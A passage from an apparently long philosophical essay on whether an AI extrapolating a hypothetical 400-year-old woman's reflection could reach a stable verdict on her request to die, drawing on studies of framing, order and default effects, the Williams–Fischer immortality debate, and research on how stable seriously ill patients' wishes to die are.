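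Halpern and Arnold (2008), in *Affective Forecasting*, found no direct research on how accurately patients foresee their future well-being or how this affects their medical decisions. So a mistaken forecast of mood need not lead to a mistaken treatment choice. Doctors also make forecasts about their patients' well-being. In Currents' *Undoing Disability Bias by Rethinking Quality of Life*, clinicians recall treating a man who already needed help with daily living and now faced quadriplegia. As they discussed a tracheostomy, they wondered how his quality of life could be good.

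Disability scholars object to treating such lives as plainly worse. *A Disability Perspective on Advance Directives*, in Bioethics Today, notes that disabled people report a quality of life nearly as high as other people do, while non-disabled people estimate it to be much lower. Researchers call this the disability paradox, though it is a paradox only if we expect the non-disabled people's estimates to be right. The article treats those estimates as a bias, and warns that people's advance instructions about their medical care may work against them if they survive with an impairment they had thought intolerable. *I Am a Wheelchair User. My Life Is Worth Living*, in Compact, also objects to health measures that give a year of disabled life less value.

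The objection also applies to Sobel's comparison with brain damage. The comparison works as a warning about how a life can look to someone who fears it, but it would be a mistake to treat that fear as evidence that the life is not worth living. Outsiders also can't respect what people say about their own lives only when they say that life is good. If outsiders should believe a quadriplegic man who says he wants to live, they need a better reason to doubt Ada than that she says she wants to die.

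## Can the order and wording of arguments change the verdict?

Two of Ada's branches could hear the same two arguments, find both convincing, and still disagree about dying now. Suppose one argument is that a long enough life must become boring, and the other is that there will always be new things to do. Let x be the strength of Ada's wish to continue, on a scale from 0 to 1. It starts at 0.5, and a branch's verdict is for life if x ends above 0.5 and for death if it ends below. The boredom argument halves x, and the variety argument moves x halfway to 1.

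If a branch hears the boredom argument first, x falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The variety argument then closes half the remaining gap to 1, which raises x to 0.625, in favour of life. If the branch hears the variety argument first, x rises to 0.75, and the boredom argument then halves it to 0.375, in favour of death.

Longer reflection widens the difference if each branch keeps hearing the two arguments in turn. Hearing the boredom argument and then the variety argument changes x to x/4 + 1/2, which leaves only 2/3 unchanged. The boredom argument lowers 2/3 to 1/3, and the variety argument raises 1/3 back to 2/3. Every branch settles into this cycle, because each round cuts its distance from the cycle to a quarter. Branches that began with different arguments are 0.25 apart after one round, about 0.31 apart after two, and eventually 1/3 apart.

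In this model the last argument always decides the verdict, since halving x cannot leave it above 0.5 and closing half the gap to 1 cannot leave it below 0.5. If the AI picked each argument by tossing a coin, about half of Ada's branches would favour death however long they ran. A split of 48 to 52 might then reflect only which argument each branch heard last.

Order can also change the strength of a wish without changing the verdict. If the boredom argument removed only a tenth of x, x would cycle between about 0.82 and 0.91, and Ada would want to live whichever argument came last.

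### When order makes no difference

Order cannot matter if arguments combine as evidence does in probability theory. Let x now be the probability that Ada's next century would be worth living by her own standards. Its log-odds are the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x), which is 0 when x is 0.5. Each piece of evidence adds or subtracts a weight, which depends on how much more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

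*final log-odds = starting log-odds + weight of the boredom evidence + weight of the variety evidence.*

Suppose the boredom evidence has a weight of −1.10, which alone would lower x from 0.5 to 0.25, as before, and the variety evidence has a weight of +1.10, which alone would raise x from 0.5 to 0.75. The weights sum to 0 in either order, so both branches end at 0.5. If the variety evidence had slightly more weight, both would favour life.

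A small change makes the order matter again. Suppose the first argument a branch accepts halves the weight of every later one. A branch that starts with boredom then has a total of −1.10 + 0.55 = −0.55, so x is about 0.37. For a branch that starts with variety, x is about 0.63.

| How the arguments act | Boredom, then variety | Variety, then boredom |
|---|---|---|
| Each moves the current wish halfway towards 0 or 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
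| Each adds a fixed weight of evidence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The first halves the weight of later ones | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The evidence model requires a claim that is true or false regardless of which arguments Ada has heard so far. She must also remember everything and count each argument only once, however often she hears it. Even if two arguments rest on the same fact, she can discount whichever comes second, so the total is the same in either order. A forecast of whether her memory will fail fits this model well. The boredom argument fits less clearly. If Ada's reflection makes something good for her, rather than revealing what was already good for her, there may be no independent claim for the argument to be evidence about.

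The halving model works only if each argument acts on her present feelings, has its full effect every time she hears it, and partly undoes the effect of whatever came before. That is more like a change of mood than like learning. One could fairly say that a branch in which she always sides with the last speaker contains no reflection at all.

An early argument can weaken later ones only if accepting it changes how Ada judges them. A branch that comes to believe a good life needs an ending may see every new pursuit as padding. Becoming harder to persuade is sometimes reasonable, as when someone who has checked a proof gives less weight to a later objection. But it is a problem here if Ada could just as reasonably have accepted the variety argument first and then resisted the boredom argument.

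### Philosophers and the trolley problem

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral cases in different orders. All the groups showed order effects of similar size, which suggests that training in argument does not protect people from them. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains that before this study, philosophers could reply that most such experiments tested only laypeople, whose mistakes need not carry over to experts.

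*Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* reports a larger test that the same two researchers ran in 2015, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. In the Switch case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. In the Push case, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path. The Drop case replaces the push with a lever that drops the victim in front of the boxcar. Each participant judged Switch and one of the other two cases on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

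Participants gave Switch an average rating of 3.2 when they judged it first, but 4.2 when they had already judged Push or Drop. Ratings of Push moved much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. People who have just condemned pushing seem to find it harder to approve of the switch, while approving of the switch first does little to make pushing more acceptable. This looks more like an early judgement constraining a later one than the last argument having the most influence. The order also changed whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When Switch came first, 24 per cent rated Push and Switch the same, compared with 45 per cent when Push came first.

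Philosophers were about as susceptible as everyone else. Those who knew the cases, or who claimed expertise or a stable prior opinion, were not detectably less susceptible. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share who rated their two cases the same rose from 26 to 56 per cent when Switch came second. That shift is bigger than among other philosophers, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman warn against reading much into the difference because they made many such comparisons.

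Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to reflect. They made this group wait at least 15 seconds before answering and encouraged them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. The group took about twice as long as the rest and were less likely to rate their two cases the same (39 per cent against 54). So reflection changed their judgements, but did not make them detectably less sensitive to order. The typical participant in this group spent only 98 seconds on the first case, so the result is weak evidence about what a century of thought could do. Schwitzgebel and Cushman are surprised by the result, and are still inclined to think that people with enough expertise would resist the influence of order.

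In a long extrapolation, an effect of order on a person's principles would be more serious, because her principles would shape many later judgements. The 2012 experiment suggested that order could have this effect. With the cases in one order, 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using a death as a means is worse than causing one as a side effect. With the cases in the other order, 46 per cent did. In 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

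### Chances of living and chances of dying

The 2015 participants also considered a hypothetical disaster that would kill hundreds of people. They could save a fixed number for certain or gamble on saving everyone, and the expected number of deaths was the same either way. When the researchers described the outcomes as deaths, 79 per cent of philosophers gambled, compared with 32 per cent when the wording was lives saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83 and 43 per cent.

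Wording can also affect people's choices about their own survival. For *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between radiation therapy and surgery, which kills some patients straight away but leaves more alive after five years. In all three groups, surgery was substantially more attractive when the researchers stated the chances of living instead of dying. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, report that 75 per cent chose surgery when given the chances of living and 58 per cent when given the chances of dying.

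Macchi and Zulato suspected that many people had misread the figures. In the mortality version, of 100 surgery patients, 10 die during treatment, 32 have died by the end of one year and 66 by the end of five. Each figure includes the earlier deaths, but a reader who adds the three figures together gets 108 deaths among 100 patients. Readers are unlikely to make this mistake with the survival version, because the people alive after five years are obviously among those alive after one.

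To test the idea, they gave 180 students either the original wording or a version in which 10 patients die during treatment, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years. With the original wording, 64 per cent chose surgery in the survival version and 22 per cent in the mortality version. With the new wording, the framing effect nearly disappeared, as 73 and 71 per cent chose surgery. In another experiment, 52 per cent of readers of the original mortality figures thought the numbers were wrong.

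So many of these people had probably misunderstood the death rates of the treatments they were choosing between. An extrapolation that corrected their factual mistakes would remove much of the disagreement without making them any wiser. Macchi and Zulato caution that their explanation is only one of several possible ones.

David Mandel has similarly suggested that, in the disaster cases, a person may hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The sure option then does sound better in the first version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that, on this explanation, the wording should have the same effect whenever people read it. But people who had just seen a similar disaster with the opposite wording gave answers closer to an even split.

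### Boxes already ticked

An advance directive is a document in which a person states what medical care she wants if she later becomes unable to decide. The form can set a default, which is the choice that stands unless she changes it. Kressel and Chapman (2007), in *The Default Effect in End-of-Life Medical Treatment Preferences*, gave 182 students forms that allowed the same choices, but some students ticked the treatments they wanted and others ticked those they wanted withheld. Students asked for more treatment on the second kind of form, where leaving a box empty meant accepting that treatment. In another experiment with 51 students, people who wrote their own living wills tended to follow the sample they had just read. The effects did not last, since neither experiment changed how students answered later questions about medical scenarios. *The Influence of Default Options on the Expression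 of End-of-Life Treatment Preferences* (Kressel, Chapman and Leventhal, 2007) found that elderly outpatients were also more likely to refuse treatment when refusal was the default.

Those documents were hypothetical, but Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues used real ones in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (2013). They randomly gave 132 patients with incurable chest diseases one of three forms. One form already had an X beside care that put comfort first, another had an X beside care that put longer life first, and a standard form had no X. Among the 94 patients in the main analysis, 77 per cent chose comfort when it was already marked, 61 per cent chose it on the standard form, and 43 per cent chose it when longer life was marked.

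If the groups were otherwise alike, and nobody chose the opposite of a default just to defy it, these figures imply that about 43 per cent of patients would choose comfort whichever option was pre-marked. Another 23 per cent would not choose it on either form, and the remaining 34 per cent would keep whichever option was pre-marked. These shares are rough because there were so few patients, but they suggest that the default changes the choice of some people, though not most.

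A follow-up call bears more directly on path dependence. An investigator telephoned the patients, explained the defaults and how the other forms differed, read their choices back, and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Of 95 patients, two decided to reconsider, and neither changed a treatment choice. So patients who now knew the same things about the forms kept the different answers that the forms had encouraged. Perhaps they had come to endorse their answers, had no strong preference, or did not think a change was worth another form with new signatures and witnesses. Still, the call shows that learning what influenced a choice does not always undo the influence.

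*Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020) found the default effect again in a larger trial, which enrolled 515 seriously ill patients. Among those who returned valid forms, 64, 50 and 38 per cent chose comfort. Although the defaults changed what patients chose on the forms, they made no difference to clinical outcomes.

Halpern and colleagues always listed the pre-marked option first, so part of their effect might have come from its position. Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, separated the effects of position and pre-marking in a study of 179 people with advanced cancer in China. When comfort care was listed first, 16 per cent chose it, but when it was both first and pre-marked, 33 per cent did. Changing the order of unmarked options had no significant effect on the patients' overall goal and affected only two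 specific choices, both about palliative care.

Thinking a little longer may not change such choices much either. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* (Rubin, Buehler and colleagues, 2019) asked 199 seriously ill hospital patients about future treatment. Some had to answer by instinct while holding a five-digit number in mind, and others had to think for at least a minute and then explain their answers. In the first group, 59 per cent would accept a breathing tube, compared with 60 per cent in the second, and the answers about feeding tubes and antibiotics were also close. The clearest difference was that 45 per cent of those who deliberated preferred low-intensity care in general, compared with 30 per cent of those who answered by instinct. The trial could have missed smaller differences, and it did not test whether deliberation protects people from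 defaults.

### New words or new facts?

Some changes to a question about how long someone wants to live should affect the answer. Donner and colleagues found in 2016 that people wish for a different lifespan when a survey guarantees their health. A man may ask for 85 years because he expects dementia by 90, and for 150 if he can be sure of staying well. He wants healthy life in both cases. The difference between his answers is not a framing effect, because the guarantee changes the future he is asked about.

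Ada's good health is a fact about her situation, so her branches need to know about it. If it were left out to keep the wording neutral, they would be answering about a life she is not going to have. But an AI advising someone whose health it could not guarantee would mislead him if it asked only about centuries of good health.

One way to distinguish new wording from new facts is to show a person both descriptions and ask whether they offer her the same thing. Most people who understood the numbers would say that 90 survivors in 100 and 10 deaths in 100 are the same. The test is harder to use when the wording also adds information. McNeil and colleagues also found that people liked surgery better when the researchers named the treatments. The name didn't change the stated probabilities, but it let people use whatever else they knew or believed about operations.

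In *Influence of selective phrasing on consent to DNAR*, Inarimori and Maeda (2026) studied how doctors' phrasing affects people deciding for a patient about a "do not attempt resuscitation" order. In some of their scenarios the doctor mentions the harms that resuscitation can cause, and in others associates the order with dying naturally. A well-informed person should know about the harms, but calling a death natural gives her little information unless she already thinks a natural death is better.

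Ada's branches could disagree in the same way about whether "dying tonight" and "completing a life of 400 years" describe the same event. A branch that thinks lives can be complete will say the second description mentions something important, while another will consider it only a kinder phrase for the same death. If the AI treats the descriptions as equivalent, it has already taken a side on one of the questions her reflection was supposed to settle.

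### What would an ideal reasoner be shown?

If we define an ideal adviser as someone whom order and wording cannot sway, then any branch of reflection that shows order or framing effects is not yet ideal. But this definition does not determine what the adviser would conclude. One perfectly consistent person could always judge Push and Switch to be equally bad, and another could always judge Push to be worse. Both would meet the definition, which gives no reason to prefer either.

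The AI also cannot always find the answer by removing the order effect from Ada's actual responses. Suppose she reasons as in the halving model, and the AI wants to give each argument a fixed weight of evidence. Measured in log-odds, the boredom argument weighs −1.10 if she hears it first and −1.61 if she hears it after the variety argument. The variety argument weighs +1.10 if she hears it first and +1.61 if she hears it second. If the AI uses both first-place weights, or both second-place weights, they cancel and Ada is exactly undecided. If it uses boredom's first-place weight and variety's second-place weight, it gets the same verdict for life that Ada reached when she heard boredom first, so choosing the weights can amount to choosing the order.

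An adviser who could take in every argument at once would not need them put in order, but she would think very differently from Ada, and someone would still have to write the descriptions she took in. Doctors already face a version of this problem. *Critical Care Physicians' Perspectives on Nudging in Communication* describes a study of 54 physicians at three Boston hospitals. The physicians regarded nudging, which means steering a choice without removing any option, as a natural part of talking to patients, but most still had ethical concerns about it.

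The AI could try many orders and compare the verdicts. But even five arguments can be ordered in 120 ways, and Ada has only a hundred branches, so the AI would have to decide which orders to leave out.

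## Have philosophers who reflected on endless life agreed?

Philosophers have not agreed on whether anyone should want to live for ever, though they have argued about it for half a century and have had time to find one another's mistakes. If they had agreed, we would have some reason to expect Ada's branches to agree too. The modern debate began in 1973 with "The Makropulos Case", in which the English philosopher Bernard Williams argued that endless life would become intolerable for anyone with a human character.

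### How Williams thinks a life runs out

Williams took his title from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos's father, a sixteenth-century court physician, tested an elixir of life on her. By the time of the play she is 342, or 337 by Connie Rosati's reading of the text, and nothing gives her any joy. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

Williams's diagnosis rests on a distinction between conditional and categorical desires, which Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) set out in *Immortality and Boredom* before attacking his conclusion. A conditional desire is one that a person has on the assumption that she will be alive. If Ada is going to be alive next week, she wants food and no toothache, but neither desire gives her a reason to stay alive. Someone who wants to die may still want painkillers in the meantime. A categorical desire, such as a desire to finish a book or see a child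 grow up, does give her a reason to go on living. Because of such desires, the question of whether to go on living doesn't arise for most people.

According to Williams, a person's character limits which categorical desires she can have. If her character stays fixed, she will eventually use them all up, and anything new that happens to her will be the sort of thing that has happened before. If her character changes, she may acquire new desires, but it is unclear that the endless life gives her what she wanted. Williams required that the survivor be her, and that the survivor's life make sense in light of the aims she has now. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes this change as acquiring categorical desires that we currently have no interest in pursuing.

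Williams did not think that people should hurry to die. Cryonics (1991), a magazine about preserving bodies at very low temperatures for later revival, calls him an apologist for death but also reports that he regarded death as an evil. On his view, someone who still has categorical desires loses something by dying. Ada is older than Makropulos, and her calm, repeated request may be a sign that she has no categorical desires left, but it may have another cause. An AI that accepted Williams's whole argument would therefore still have to find out whether any remained.

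### Water, novels and mathematics

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures. Some pleasures are self-exhausting, meaning that a person who has had them once has little wish to repeat them. Others, such as good food, music and sex, stay attractive if she spaces them suitably over time, a condition the blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020) stresses in its summary of the reply. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it.

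The water example doesn't show what Fischer needs it to show, which is that repeatable pleasures can give a person a reason to stay alive for them. Thirst is a conditional desire, and hardly anyone stays alive for the next glass of water. Fischer also imagines a healthy, comfortable life with good meals and beautiful music every week and great sex once a month, for ever. He grants that this life lacks most of what people care about, but finds it implausible that someone living it would have no reason to prefer going on to dying. Williams's defenders could answer that she would want these pleasures only if she were going to be alive anyway.

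Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin therefore add desires directed at other people and the world. They suspect Williams's side of picturing life as a library with a large but finite number of books. But people keep writing novels, and an old one may offer something new to a reader who has lived more since she last read it. New diseases keep appearing, so medical researchers need not run out of work. A researcher who wants a cure found, however, may not mind who finds it. If an AI could do the work without her, her desire for a cure might be as strong as ever but no longer give her a reason to go on living.

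1000-Word Philosophy mentions love, friendship and self-improvement as further desires that might never run out. These desires avoid that difficulty, since nobody else can be Ada's friend in her place. In a later article, Fischer agrees with Kieran Setiya that activities with a goal can lose their appeal once a person achieves the goal, while some activities without a goal can stay compelling indefinitely.

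Shelly Kagan, who sides with Williams, imagines an immortal who comes across an unsolved problem in mathematics and no longer cares, having done so much mathematics already. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin ask why mathematics should lose its appeal if the immortal takes breaks. Here the two sides make opposite predictions about an experience nobody has had.

Rosati, who made a case against ideal advisers in 1995, argued in a 2013 chapter on immortality and agency that whether endless life would become intolerable depends on the person. Some people find almost everything interesting, and others are happy with very little. An extended life might be bad for someone with narrow interests who is easily and intolerably bored, or for someone in very poor circumstances, but human character as such does not make it bad. This seems right as a reply to Williams, who claimed that endless life would *necessarily*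 become intolerable.

Gorman defends a weaker version of his thesis. A few people with unusual psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. Philosophers disagree about how much certainty such a bet requires. Burley (2009) reports Fischer's objection that Williams requires boredom to be unthinkable in an immortal life, though nobody requires this of an ordinary one.

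### Always one more week

On Nagel's deprivation account, dying can be bad at 82 or 400 as well as at 25. Nagel grants that people find an early death more tragic, but he holds that a loss everyone suffers is still a loss.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel says that he would always choose another week of life over dying in five minutes, and concludes, by a kind of mathematical induction, that he would be glad to live for ever. The argument works only if he keeps making that choice every week, and Williams predicts that at some point he won't. If Nagel does always want another week, he would never use an option to die, but it doesn't follow that he should give the option up, because he might be wrong about some later week. Nagel also wonders whether Williams is more easily bored than he is, in which case each may be right about himself.

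### Would anything matter without a deadline?

Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) reaches a conclusion close to Williams's without relying on boredom. In his account, we understand a life as a series of stages, each with its own tasks, and these stages make sense because life has a limited length. Much of what we value, including health, safety and courage, matters to us because we can be harmed and can die. Limited time also forces us to decide what is worth doing first. Scheffler argues that people who had never faced these limits might not value things as we do, so we cannot assume our present values would continue in a life without death.

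One answer is that death is only one source of scarcity. An immortal still cannot spend tonight with two friends in different cities. Her daughter will be seven for only one year. A quarrel can end a friendship for good, and people who cannot die can still suffer pain or lose a limb. These limits would give her reasons to choose and to be brave. Her values might still differ from ours, since some choices would matter less if she could make up for them later, but Scheffler needs more than a difference in values to show that such a life would be bad.

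His argument also applies more clearly to some immortals than to others. Stephen Cave distinguishes medical immortality, in which a person does not age or fall ill but could still die in an accident, from true immortality, in which she cannot die. Ada has at most medical immortality, and her friends may not have even that.

### With and without a way out

The New Statesman's *Is the quest for immortality worse than death?* (2019) describes an elixir whose effects nobody can reverse, in a world where suicide is not an option. Makropulos was in a much better position, because she could die by refusing the next dose.

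If Ada keeps the option to die, Williams, Nagel and Fischer could all advise her, for now, to live as long as something makes her want to and to keep that option. They would still disagree about whether she will ever want to use it. Gorman's warning is also much weaker in this case, because someone who makes the bet and loses can choose to die.

The 48 of Ada's branches that want to die now and the 27 that want to die later could all accept Williams's theory and disagree only about whether Ada has any categorical desires left, which the AI could investigate. The other 25, which never want to die, could all agree with Fischer. Of these, 16 would accept compulsory immortality, and nine would not trust the forecast enough to do so.

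Compulsory immortality does require a great deal of trust. Suppose Ada has a 1 per cent chance in each century of losing all her categorical desires for good. The chance that she still has some after n centuries is 0.99 to the power n, which is about 37 per cent after 100 centuries and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. In an endless life she would almost certainly lose them eventually, even though the loss is unlikely in any given century. Fischer could reply that the loss need not be permanent, or that the risk might shrink quickly enough as she learned how to live. But even if boredom is never *necessary*, it does not follow that she would escape it for ever.

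An option to die has little effect on Scheffler's argument, because Ada has no deadline if she can use the option whenever she likes. People also can't always use such an option. In her 2026 essay *Should we want to die?*, Fileva argues that having the choice to live longer is better than not having it, and that nobody would have to live longer than they wished unless a dystopia made anti-ageing treatment obligatory. But she also expects that some people would want to stop living and be unable to bring themselves to do it, like someone who cannot leave a cult or a very bad job. Her Makropulos is jaded but still afraid of death, which is close to what Yudkowsky calls muddle, and a legal right to refuse the elixir would not resolve it.

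Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, but Buben (2023) reports in *Dying to Live* that they are very unlikely to oppose assisted dying, because nearly all of them also defend individual freedom in biomedical choices. In a 2012 poll on the website of the IEET, a transhumanist institute, one respondent asked for immortality with an option to unplug.

Some of this support is for a death that people hope to reverse. Buben defends assisted dying for people who want doctors to preserve their bodies before disease damages their brains, and says they would describe the procedure as more like hibernation. A person can accept this argument and still reject a permanent death like the one Ada is requesting. The general defence of individual freedom covers her request better, but it concerns who should decide and does not imply that she would be right to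 die.

Buben also quotes Roberto Manzocco's suggestion that enhanced people could control their desires and avoid boredom. Williams would ask whether someone whose interests had been rebuilt to last for ever was still living the life Ada wanted. Ada might say yes, if endless curiosity is part of being more the person she wishes to be.

### What 1,113 philosophers chose

In 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers, and 1,785 people, or 23 per cent of those they contacted, completed the survey. One question was "Immortality (would you choose it?): yes or no?" Of the 1,113 who answered it, 44.9 per cent accepted or leaned towards yes, 41.3 per cent accepted or leaned towards no, and 13.8 per cent gave some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

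Even the small lead for yes may come from who chose to answer. Each philosopher had to answer 50 questions and could volunteer for 50 more. Only about 300 people had the immortality question among their compulsory 50. Of this group, including those who skipped the question or felt too unfamiliar with it, 37 per cent said yes and 44 per cent said no, compared with 43 and 40 per cent of everyone who saw it. Philosophers who volunteered for extra questions seem to have been keener on living for ever. But the lead for no in such a small group could also be due to chance, so the survey gives no good evidence of a majority either way.

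The wording leaves open whether an immortal could still choose to die. If Ada's branches were asked the same question, as few as 16 might say yes if they took it to mean compulsory immortality, and as many as 52 might if they took it to include an option to die. So some of the philosophers who gave opposite answers may have had the same preferences.

We also learn little about long reflection from the answers, since many respondents may never have studied the subject. Tsuruta, in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered*, says most philosophers who have discussed immortality since Williams have argued that an immortal life would not be a human life. Tsuruta disagrees and concludes that an immortal life can be desirable. Specialists were still arguing in 2023, when Cave and Fischer published a book-length debate on the question, *Should You Choose to Live Forever*.

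### From many people to one

Suppose every philosopher in the survey could reflect along a hundred branches, as Ada does, and let p be the share of one philosopher's branches that would choose immortality. The survey collected one answer from each person, so it can estimate only the average of p across philosophers. Without the "other" answers, the estimate is about 0.52 (500/960).

An average of 0.52 could mean that p is 1 for 52 per cent of philosophers and 0 for the rest. Each philosopher's branches would then agree completely, and all the disagreement would be between people. But p could also be 0.52 for every philosopher, in which case each of them would be as divided as Ada. The variance of the answers has two parts:

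*0.52 × (1 − 0.52) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between people.*

The left side is about 0.25. The first term on the right measures disagreement among one person's branches, and the second measures disagreement between people. The survey determines only their sum.

Rosati's reply to Williams suggests that the second term is large. If endless life suits some characters and not others, Nagel could reach one answer and Williams another every time they reflected carefully. Ada's branches all start with the same character, so the philosophers' disagreement would be a poor guide to whether her branches would disagree. It would be a better guide if reflection changed her character, because her branches could then come to differ as much as Williams and Nagel do.

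The philosophers also share influences that Ada's branches may not. Fileva suspects that Williams's view expresses an adaptive preference, which is a tendency to think better of what we can have than of what we can't. People who will die within decades have a motive to believe that a longer life would be tedious. Ada has no such motive, though after 400 years she might have adapted to living on. So even unanimous agreement among mortal philosophers would have been weak evidence about her.

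### Can a view of endless life confirm itself?

A branch that adopts Williams's view may no longer start long projects, because it expects to lose interest in them. Without such projects it will have fewer categorical desires, and its life may seem as empty as Williams predicted. A branch that adopts Fischer's view may take on so much that it never asks whether to go on. Each view would help produce the experience that supports it. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain how two branches could reflect for centuries without coming closer to agreement.

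Suppose Ada has five long projects. Half of her projects end each decade, and she starts four new ones only if she began the decade with at least four. Hearing Williams's argument makes her drop two projects, and hearing Fischer's makes her add one. These numbers are invented averages, so the number of projects can be a fraction.

| Long projects | Williams, then Fischer | Fischer, then Williams |
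|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 5 |
| After the first argument | 3 | 6 |
| Twenty years later | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| After the second argument | 1.75 | 5.5 |
| Twenty years after that | 0.44 | 7.38 |

Ada has heard both arguments in both branches, but she is heading towards no projects in the first and eight in the second. In the halving model of boredom and variety, the last argument always determined the outcome. Here the first one does, because by the time Ada hears the second, her way of life has made it too weak to matter. The first branch would recover if Fischer's argument were strong enough to make her add four projects instead of one.

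The evidence from philosophers is mixed. Bourget and Chalmers compared the same people's answers in 2009 and 2020 to the 30 questions that were in both surveys. Most of the shifts were under 2 points, although changes in opposite directions would have cancelled out. The immortality question was new in 2020, so they could not track it. Fischer still rejects Williams's thesis about thirty years after his first reply, but he has changed his mind on the related question of whether it is rational to fear death. In 2020 he argued that it is, at least somewhat, and other philosophers have since persuaded him that it is not.

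Williams also kept taking on long projects. He was 42 when he gave the lecture that his essay was based on, and he wrote books for another three decades. This counts only a little against the hypothesis, because he expected an ordinary lifespan and his theory gave him no reason to abandon projects that would fit into one.

An AI could test the hypothesis more directly by giving some of the branches that accept Williams's view a century of demanding work among people they cared about. If they became absorbed in the work and still concluded that Ada should die, a lack of projects was not sustaining their verdict. It would also count against the hypothesis if branches that accepted Williams's view kept returning to long projects without any help, or if the busy branches lost interest in life as often as the idle ones.

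## How stable are real people's wishes to live or die?

Researchers have asked seriously ill people the same questions about living or dying more than once, over days, months or a few years, and counted how many changed their answers. No study can test whether a person would still want to die after a century of demanding work. Anyone for whom this subject is painful or pressing can talk to a crisis line at any hour, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland.

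People change their answers for different reasons. A dying man's will to live may fade during a night of breathlessness and return by the afternoon, which is a passing fluctuation. A woman may stop wanting to die when treatment lifts her depression, which is recovery. Someone else may, over many years, come to see her life as complete, with no illness to explain it, which is a lasting change of values. Only a change of values resembles the deeper disagreement among Ada's branches. Most studies cannot distinguish it from the other two because they record people's answers but not their reasons.

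### From one morning to the next

Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999), in *Will to live in the terminally ill*, asked cancer patients in a Canadian palliative care unit to rate their will to live on a 100-millimetre line twice a day for as long as they stayed. Of 585 patients admitted over about 18 months, 168 were well enough to take part and agreed. The median change was under 10 millimetres, both between ratings 12 hours apart and between ratings 30 days apart. But each patient's largest change averaged 33.1 millimetres over 12 hours, 48.8 over a week and 68.0 over 30 days.

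The two results are compatible. Suppose a patient's ratings over four days are 80, 78, 82, 45, 79, 81, 80 and 83. Her median change is 3 and her largest is 37. A doctor would find a strong wish to live at every rating except the fourth. The largest change will always look dramatic, since it comes from each patient's most extreme pair of ratings, but it may matter most for an irreversible decision, which could be made at the bad moment.

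Depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and general well-being were the best predictors of the ratings. Carver (1999), in a commentary also titled *Will to Live in the Terminally Ill*, notes that anxiety and depression mattered more early on, and breathlessness more as death approached. The results leave out the sickest patients because the researchers did not approach people who were too confused, weak or ill (PsychiatryOnline). Giving a low rating is also different from asking to die. *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases* describes the will to live as partly instinctual, so it can weaken or recover without the person reconsidering anything.

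### Two interviews, four months apart

Emanuel, Fairclough and Emanuel (2000), in *Attitudes and Desires Related to Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Suicide*, interviewed 988 Americans whose doctors thought they had six months or less to live. Of these patients, 60.2 per cent supported, in general, allowing doctors to end a patient's life on request, but only 10.6 per cent had seriously considered an assisted death for themselves. Two to six months later, the researchers went back to the patients who were still alive. The 620 who gave usable answers both times divide as follows.

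| | Considering it at the second interview | Not considering it |
|---|---|---|
| Had considered it at the first interview | 35 | 36 |
| Had not considered it | 29 | 520 |

The study is best known for finding that about half of the patients who had considered an assisted death no longer did when asked again. But 555 of the 620 patients, or 90 per cent, gave the same answer both times. Most of those 555 never considered an assisted death.

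Some of the 65 switches may not be changes of mind. Suppose 6 per cent of patients were considering an assisted death throughout, nobody changed their mind, and each patient had a 5.5 per cent chance of giving the wrong answer at each interview. About 35 patients would say yes twice, and about 32 would switch in each direction, which is close to what happened. But random errors would not favour patients with particular symptoms, and the patients who had newly begun to consider an assisted death were more likely to be depressed or short of breath. Patients with depressive symptoms had about five times the odds of newly considering it, although with so few patients the true ratio could be anywhere from just over 1 to 23.

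The researchers also interviewed the caregivers of 256 patients who had died. One had died by assisted suicide, one had earlier survived a suicide attempt, and one had repeatedly asked for her life to be ended. None of the three had been considering an assisted death at the first interview, so even a determined wish can be new. Emanuel and colleagues concluded that doctors should not treat such requests as settled and should look for depression and untreated breathlessness.

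People also change their minds about whether assisted dying is acceptable. In *Stability of Attitudes Regarding Physician-Assisted Suicide* (1999), up to a third of participants had done so by a follow-up interview. But someone's view of what doctors may do is a poor guide to what she wants for herself, as the gap between 60.2 and 10.6 per cent suggests.

### Reviews that seem to disagree

Far more research exists on which treatments people want near the end of life. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies that followed these preferences over time. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70 per cent of preferences stayed the same. Preferences to forgo a treatment were more stable than preferences to receive one.

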